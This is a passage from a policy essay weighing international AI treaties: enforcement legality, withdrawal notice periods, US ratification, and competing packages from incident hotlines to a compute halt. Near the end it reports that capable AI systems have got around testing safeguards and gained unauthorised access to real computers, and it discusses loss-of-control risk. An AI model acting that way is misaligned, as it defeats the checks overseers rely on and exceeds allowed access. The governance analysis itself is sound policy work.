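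Critics can object that this coerces countries that agreed to nothing. Legally, the objection is much stronger against the use of force than against the chip ban. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. The parties can promise not to complain about one another's attacks, but they cannot give up the right of a non-party, such as Switzerland, to complain. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. Sellers, by contrast, are mostly within their rights to refuse to sell chips, although trade agreements may limit this.

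The moral reply is that a state that endangers everyone cannot claim that its project is its own business. The strength of this reply depends on how great the danger is. The ceiling in the Scher draft is a precaution, which is a weak justification for an attack. Using force only against far larger projects would be easier to defend. Force would still be applied unequally, since a coalition is unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

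Past attempts to stop nuclear programs have had mixed results. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

### When the limits should end

A treaty can end because it has achieved its goal or because a member wants to leave. Finke surveyed comparable agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris climate agreement and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some have end dates, but none describes what would show that the danger had passed. They deal mainly with members that want to leave before the goal has been met.

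A compute limit needs criteria for relaxing or ending it more than a ban on germ weapons does, because most governments want the benefits of better AI as soon as it is safe. Finke separates relaxation conditions, which raise the limit in steps, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. Simple conditions are easy to check but are weak evidence of safety. If a pause lasted a fixed five years, developers could spend it preparing to race when it ended. If the condition were that no serious AI incidents occur, anyone who wanted to keep the limits would be tempted to cause one. Progress in safety research would be a much better measure, but experts do not agree on how much is enough.

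Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This favors a government that wants the limits removed, because it can reject every proposal and wait. Under the Scher draft, the limits continue until the council agrees to lift them, which favors a government that wants to hold its rival back. Negotiators may spend longer arguing about what happens if they cannot agree than about the conditions.

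### How a single state may leave

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause and the other parties do not consent, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice. A treaty without an exit clause is therefore harder to leave.

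Article 62 lets a state leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely case in AI is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But if the treaty already mentions that risk, as a carefully drafted one would, a government could hardly claim that the parties had not foreseen it. A state that wants to be able to leave for this reason should ask for an express right to do so.

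Many arms treaties let a party withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. North Korea used such a clause in March 1993 to announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended the decision one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the notice remained. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the IAEA's board. Many states have never recognized the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. The dispute made little practical difference. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions without needing to decide whether the country was still a member.

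| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention and New START | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year |
| Scher and colleagues' proposal | 1 year, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which an outside state that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so notice should take no longer than that if members are to leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements that the legal scholars Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, falling at the 28th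 percentile. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically catch up.

The reasoning above leaves out that a long notice period can also deter states from joining. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a government, but each year there is a 10% chance that events make the treaty harmful to it, at a loss of 10 a month until it can leave. With four months' notice, the expected loss is 10% of 40, or 4, so joining is worthwhile. With 12 months' notice, it is 10% of 120, or 12, so the government stays out.

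A long notice period protects the states that remain in an agreement when another leaves. If a remaining state needs ten months to rehire its researchers and restart its programme, four months' notice could leave it six months behind. The departing state can also prepare quietly before giving notice. Easy exit therefore means that a state gives up less by joining, but can rely less on the other members' promises.

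Scher and colleagues propose the strictest terms for leaving. During the year of notice, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. A government that wanted to resume development would gain nothing by leaving on these terms, so it would probably break the treaty instead. The right to withdraw would therefore have little practical use, and governments would count that against joining.

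A compromise could tie the length of notice to the reason for leaving:

*A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice. It may withdraw on four months' notice if it gives the other parties evidence that a state outside this agreement is acquiring the means to exceed the training limit. Inspections shall continue until the notice expires.*

The other parties could dispute the evidence, but they could not veto the departure. They would also learn of the outside threat, and might prefer to raise the limit together.

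### Approval at home

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote, so a minority can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 votes for and 51 against. A president can avoid the two-thirds requirement with an executive agreement, made either on the president's own authority or with simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the first American–Soviet limits on offensive missiles that way in 1972.

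A US president can quickly make an agreement alone, but it is easy to abandon. The United States joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, then left, rejoined and left again as the presidency changed hands. President Obama made the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme as a political commitment, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Chinese leaders would know that an AI agreement made this way in 2027 might not outlast the change of president in January 2029.

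The president's own authority may also be too narrow for the harder commitments. A hotline or an exchange of testing methods needs little new law. But Congress would probably have to pass a statute to stop American companies from training large models, as it did to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 1961 law, since amended, also bars the government from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation, though lawyers would argue over whether a frontier model counts as an armament.

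Senate consent to a treaty can take months. The Senate approved New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 to 26 more than eight months after it was signed. If training efficiency triples every year, a compute ceiling would become about half as strict in that time. Negotiators would have to set the ceiling lower initially or let the common body adjust it, and senators may dislike approving a limit that foreigners can change.

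Legislative consent to a treaty does not guarantee that a country will stay in it. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president may do so. Congress can try to prevent this by law. A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and a law carrying out an AI treaty could contain the same rule. China's legislature follows the Communist Party leadership and presents no comparable hurdle, so a Chinese signature is easier to get but depends heavily on one leader's judgement.

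New START had nearly everything treaty drafters want, including precise limits, inspections and a large majority in the US Senate. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the full extension in early 2021, days before the treaty would have expired. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

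Neither country ever used the withdrawal clause. Russia stopped performing the parts it disliked but remained a party, so a notice period for withdrawal could not have prevented this. The treaty then expired when relations were too poor to agree on a replacement, and its text did not permit another extension. An AI treaty could let the parties extend it as often as they like by exchanging notes, with the Senate approving that power at the start, though both governments would still have to agree to each extension.

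## Combining the commitments into a package states might accept

Negotiators usually bundle commitments, because a government that dislikes one clause may still sign if another gives it something it wants. China might agree not to publish its most dangerous models in exchange for a steadier supply of chips. Kenya might support a ceiling on training that it will never reach if the same text guarantees it access to good models. To find such trades, negotiators can start with what each government says it wants.

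### What governments say they want

The United States refuses global control of AI but bargains with China directly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the members proposed for the UN's new scientific panel on AI. A year after Kratsios's speech, Trump made much the same point to the General Assembly, but that same month he agreed with Xi to set up the channel for AI incidents. Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

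The US government may object only to institutions in which other countries could outvote it, and be willing to accept limits it negotiated with China alone. Or it may object to limits of any kind, which would fit the record at least as well, because nothing the two governments have announced restricts what American companies build or sell.

China says it wants oversight within the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing a UN-based institution to govern AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent body, based in Shanghai, that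 will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented the organization as China's answer to the call of the Global South, and Secretary-General Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

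Neither report mentions limits on AI, inspections or any specific duty on members, and neither gives a date for the agreement to take effect. For now the organization exists mainly as a formal agreement, and joining it appears to require very little of a state. China also gives up little by supporting UN oversight while Washington blocks it. The 2023 initiative does not specify whether China would let a UN body inspect its data centres. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

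Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, to broker an AI deal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would seek common global principles and standards, according to *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

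On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should rally behind one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Burnham read out part of a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute. In it, the institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that it is highly uncertain how far this will go, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s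 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The United States, China, India and the European Union already belong to the G20, which is an advantage. But its declarations are not binding, and it normally acts by consensus, so any large member can weaken the text. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report of 4 December, says the plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Beijing may also question whether Britain is a neutral broker. Britain's institute tests American models before release, and the UK Cabinet Office statement with Norway combines shared safety testing with joint work on AI for defence, as is normal between allies.

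Developing countries ask mainly for access to the technology and a say in the rules. Guterres expressed the second demand in Shanghai: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Stauffacher would offer these countries access in exchange for their support, but insists that the access be real, funded and early. About a third of humanity is still offline, and donated chips are useless without electricity, connections and engineers, so he wants development banks to fund energy, connectivity, computing and skills together. He thinks most of the benefit would come from adapting open models to local languages, laws, farming and health care, at a fraction of the cost of training a new model.

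If he is right, rich countries could meet much of this demand with money and older models, without sharing anything sensitive. Europe may be harder to satisfy because it wants the newest systems. In August the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Dutch users had lost Fable and Mythos solely because of an American decision, in which Europe had no say and no right of appeal.

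### The September call for control of frontier models

Many of these demands appear together in a short text from September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries on 21 September, along with the president of the European Commission. When the Dutch government published the call the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. It makes three requests:

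- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

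The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Kazakhstan also signed, two months after joining China's new organization, so governments do not yet see these initiatives as rivals. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The signatories have little power over the companies they address, except for the Commission, whose rules already reach foreign developers. They ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and the two governments that host most frontier developers did not sign. Their request for an institution is more useful to someone drafting an agreement, because a duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold requires almost nothing of a state until that happens, and the meeting gives states a chance to agree on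 more.

Britain, France and Japan signed a similar text seven weeks later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories are nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. They promise to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories are much more cautious about institutions, recognising only the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did any Chinese developer.

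### What the UN's new bodies can do

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The Panel presented its first report at the meeting to give governments a shared body of evidence.

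Neither body can impose rules. The Panel's reports can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military uses. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. Any member can propose a General Assembly resolution before then, but persuading the US government to trust the UN would be "an extremely uphill task".

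The Dialogue gives the many countries outside the G20 a voice, which is one of the two things they ask for. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the UN concentrate on problems that national measures cannot handle, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Countries without their own AI institute would gain most from that.

### Three packages compared

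The least demanding package would oblige the US and China to notify each other of incidents through the US–China incident channel, and would add an exchange of testing practices. It could start with these two countries and admit others later.

Stauffacher proposes a three-layer system. The first layer would be a narrow set of binding rules for systems above his threshold, addressing the risks that frontier systems escape human control and that people use advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. In the second layer, states would cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods, incident formats and model documentation. Each state would decide everything else for itself, including rules on deployment, content, data and industrial strategy. He compares this variety to federalism, since countries could learn from one another's experiments.

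Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, with a ceiling on training, monitored chips and restricted research. Development of application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue. They admit that the political will for this does not exist, and propose four stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and ending with the full agreement.

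| | Incident exchange and shared testing practice | Stauffacher's narrow core | The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What freedom does the state lose? | The freedom to stay silent when a system on its territory breaks into foreign computers | The freedom to develop the very largest systems without meeting agreed safety duties | The freedom to train above the ceiling, do restricted research or keep large chip clusters unmonitored |
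| Who gets to see what? | The other side sees incident notices and testing methods, but no test results | Unspecified, because the proposal has no inspection scheme | Inspectors see chips and how their owners use them, and question researchers |
| Who decides? | Each state | The parties negotiate the duties, and the UN Scientific Panel reviews the threshold | A council of the United States and China, which may add members |
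| How quickly can the state take the concession back? | At once, except for facts already disclosed | Unspecified, though many security treaties allow exit after 3 to 12 months | After 12 months, and only by giving up its large clusters |

The blanks in the middle column are a serious weakness because Stauffacher's core is binding but gives a rival state no way to check whether a developer has met its duties. States could add a register of large chip clusters and inspections of the few sites able to train a covered system, but they would then have to concede more than the core appears to require.

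### Who would refuse, and what might change its mind

No government named here has formally responded to any of these packages, so the judgements below are inferences from governments' stated positions and past conduct.

China is more likely than the United States to refuse the incident exchange, probably over the definition of an incident. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so a broad definition would make Beijing answer for attacks by strangers who had downloaded a Chinese model. American developers mostly host their models and would have fewer such cases to report. The parties could limit the reporting duty to systems that a developer itself runs, and agree on a list of examples. The prediction that China is more likely to refuse is the least certain, since Washington might also object because most frontier developers are American and it would at first send most of the notices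 about hosted systems.

The United States would be the state most likely to refuse Stauffacher's core, because it puts the Scientific Panel in charge of reviewing the threshold. Since the United States voted against the Panel's members, it is very unlikely to let the Panel influence which American models fall under binding rules. The Panel could instead publish a recommendation, and the threshold would change only if every state that hosts a covered developer agreed. That would give Washington and Beijing a veto, which either could use to keep an outdated threshold in place. Developing countries would lose influence and could reasonably ask for firmer promises of access in return.

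The core might also trouble China for a reason Stauffacher does not discuss. He counts on open Chinese models to give poorer countries access. But a developer cannot prevent the misuse of a model it has published, so a strict duty to prevent misuse would in effect ban publishing any model above the threshold. An explicit right to publish covered models that test below an agreed danger level would remove most of that conflict.

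The United States would also be the most likely to refuse the halt, because the ceiling is lower than the compute already used for widely available models and would end the American lead. Raising the ceiling to today's frontier would make the halt easier to accept, though Scher and colleagues would object that nobody knows whether that level is safe.

A conditional halt might work better, because the governments' disagreement about the danger makes an immediate halt impossible but a conditional one easier to sign. The two governments could agree now that if a joint test shows a model can do AI research without human help, they will meet within 14 days and start no larger training run for 90 days. A government that sees a 5% chance of that result would expect to lose little by agreeing, since it would probably never have to pause. A more worried government might put the chance at 60% and expect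 to lose more, but it would also value the pause far more.

Scher and colleagues argue, in a strong reply, that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a model that has it. Once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which needs more intrusive inspection. A conditional halt would also depend on a test that one side may dispute. And since companies already use AI to build their next models, officials may not regard the event that would trigger the halt as remote, and the promise would then no longer seem easy to make.

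Other countries might object to the halt because two powers could change their obligations. India, which has no guaranteed seat on the council, would probably refuse such terms. A right to leave immediately after any amendment it rejects might satisfy India, but every such right makes the halt less complete.

### The case against any treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reject binding limits altogether. They argue that the United States would keep its word while authoritarian governments cheated, caught up and perhaps overtook it. Even people within one country disagree about what "safe" or "fair" AI means, so rival countries have little chance of agreeing. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because the aim was clear and the components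 were scarce or bulky. They do call dialogue between countries on AI safety "wise", and would probably tolerate a voluntary incident exchange.

Their objection about values is persuasive against a treaty on fairness or democratic principles, but it hardly applies to one limited to pathogens, cyberattack and loss of control. They are partly right that China could catch up, since a ceiling above its present level would leave it room to do so. Whether the United States should accept that depends on what it would get in return.

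Let *r* be the amount by which a treaty lowers the chance of a catastrophe, *D* the damage that catastrophe would do to the United States, *V* the value of the lead it gives up, *u* the chance that China cheats undetected, and *W* what America loses if that happens. Signing is worthwhile when

*r* × *D* > *V* + *u* × *W*

With *D* = 1,000, *V* = 40, *W* = 200 and a 30% chance of undetected cheating (*u*), the right-hand side is 100, so the treaty has to lower the risk by more than 10 percentage points. If better verification cuts *u* to 5%, the requirement falls to 5 points.

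The two usual replies to McBride and Thierer address different parts of this inequality. The argument from mutual risk is that *r* × *D* is large, because an AI system that escapes control endangers the country that built it as well as its rivals. The argument from verification is that inspectors can make *u* small. But verification alone cannot justify a treaty. If *r* is only one point, the left-hand side is 10, and the United States should refuse even if cheating were impossible, because it would lose a lead worth 40.

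McBride and Thierer's case therefore rests mostly on their belief that the danger is small. In January 2025 they cited research indicating that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The September call reports that capable systems have since got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Such incidents make loss of control less speculative, though they do not show how likely a catastrophe is or how much a treaty would help.

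Agreements have sometimes bound illiberal states, so the claim that they never do is too strong. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while American inspectors watched, but it cheated on the biological weapons convention, which had no inspectors. For AI, this is a reason to prefer limits on large chip clusters, which outsiders can count, over research bans and waiting periods, where cheating could happen inside a company's own network.

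### Which commitments should come first

Smaller commitments can make larger ones possible. Incident notices give each side a working contact and a record of how honestly the other reports. Shared testing methods define a danger level that both can measure, which Stauffacher's capability threshold and a conditional halt both require. Chip registers and trial inspections show whether a ceiling would be enforceable. A ceiling would give safety research more time, and progress in that research could justify lifting it.

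Some of these steps can begin before others are agreed. A chip register does not depend on an agreed definition of an incident, and it becomes harder to compile every year. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips and a register misses 5% of them, or 500,000. If the stock doubles every year, a register that starts two years later and misses the same share will leave out 2 million. Governments should therefore begin counting chips while they are still negotiating the hotline.

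A modest agreement can also take the place of a better one. In the early 1960s, radioactive fallout made nuclear testing unpopular. The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, and much of the public pressure faded. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. An AI hotline could have the same effect if two leaders present it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Having many forums adds to the danger, because a government under pressure can join whichever one has the weakest requirements.

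The ozone agreements went better, with the detailed Montreal Protocol following the vague Vienna Convention after only two years. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in between, and industry was developing substitutes, neither of which an AI negotiator can arrange. But the governments that adopted the convention had also asked for negotiations on a protocol to finish by 1987 if possible. A first AI agreement could copy that with dated steps:

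*Within 12 months each party shall declare the AI chips at two sites of its choice and admit the other's experts for a trial count. Within 24 months the parties shall publish the results and meet to decide on a limit for training. If one party fails to do so, the other may suspend its own declarations, but both shall continue to send incident notices.*

The last sentence matters because letting the whole agreement lapse if the talks fail, though an obvious way to force progress, would close the hotline just when relations were getting worse.

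The package should also set dates for access. Suppliers would lose their bargaining power if they delivered everything before other countries accepted any duty, but delivering only at the end would repeat the disappointment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could release funding and services in instalments as each country sets up an incident contact, adopts the reporting format and secures the systems it receives. A poor country should not have to pay for those measures itself, so part of the first instalment should cover them.
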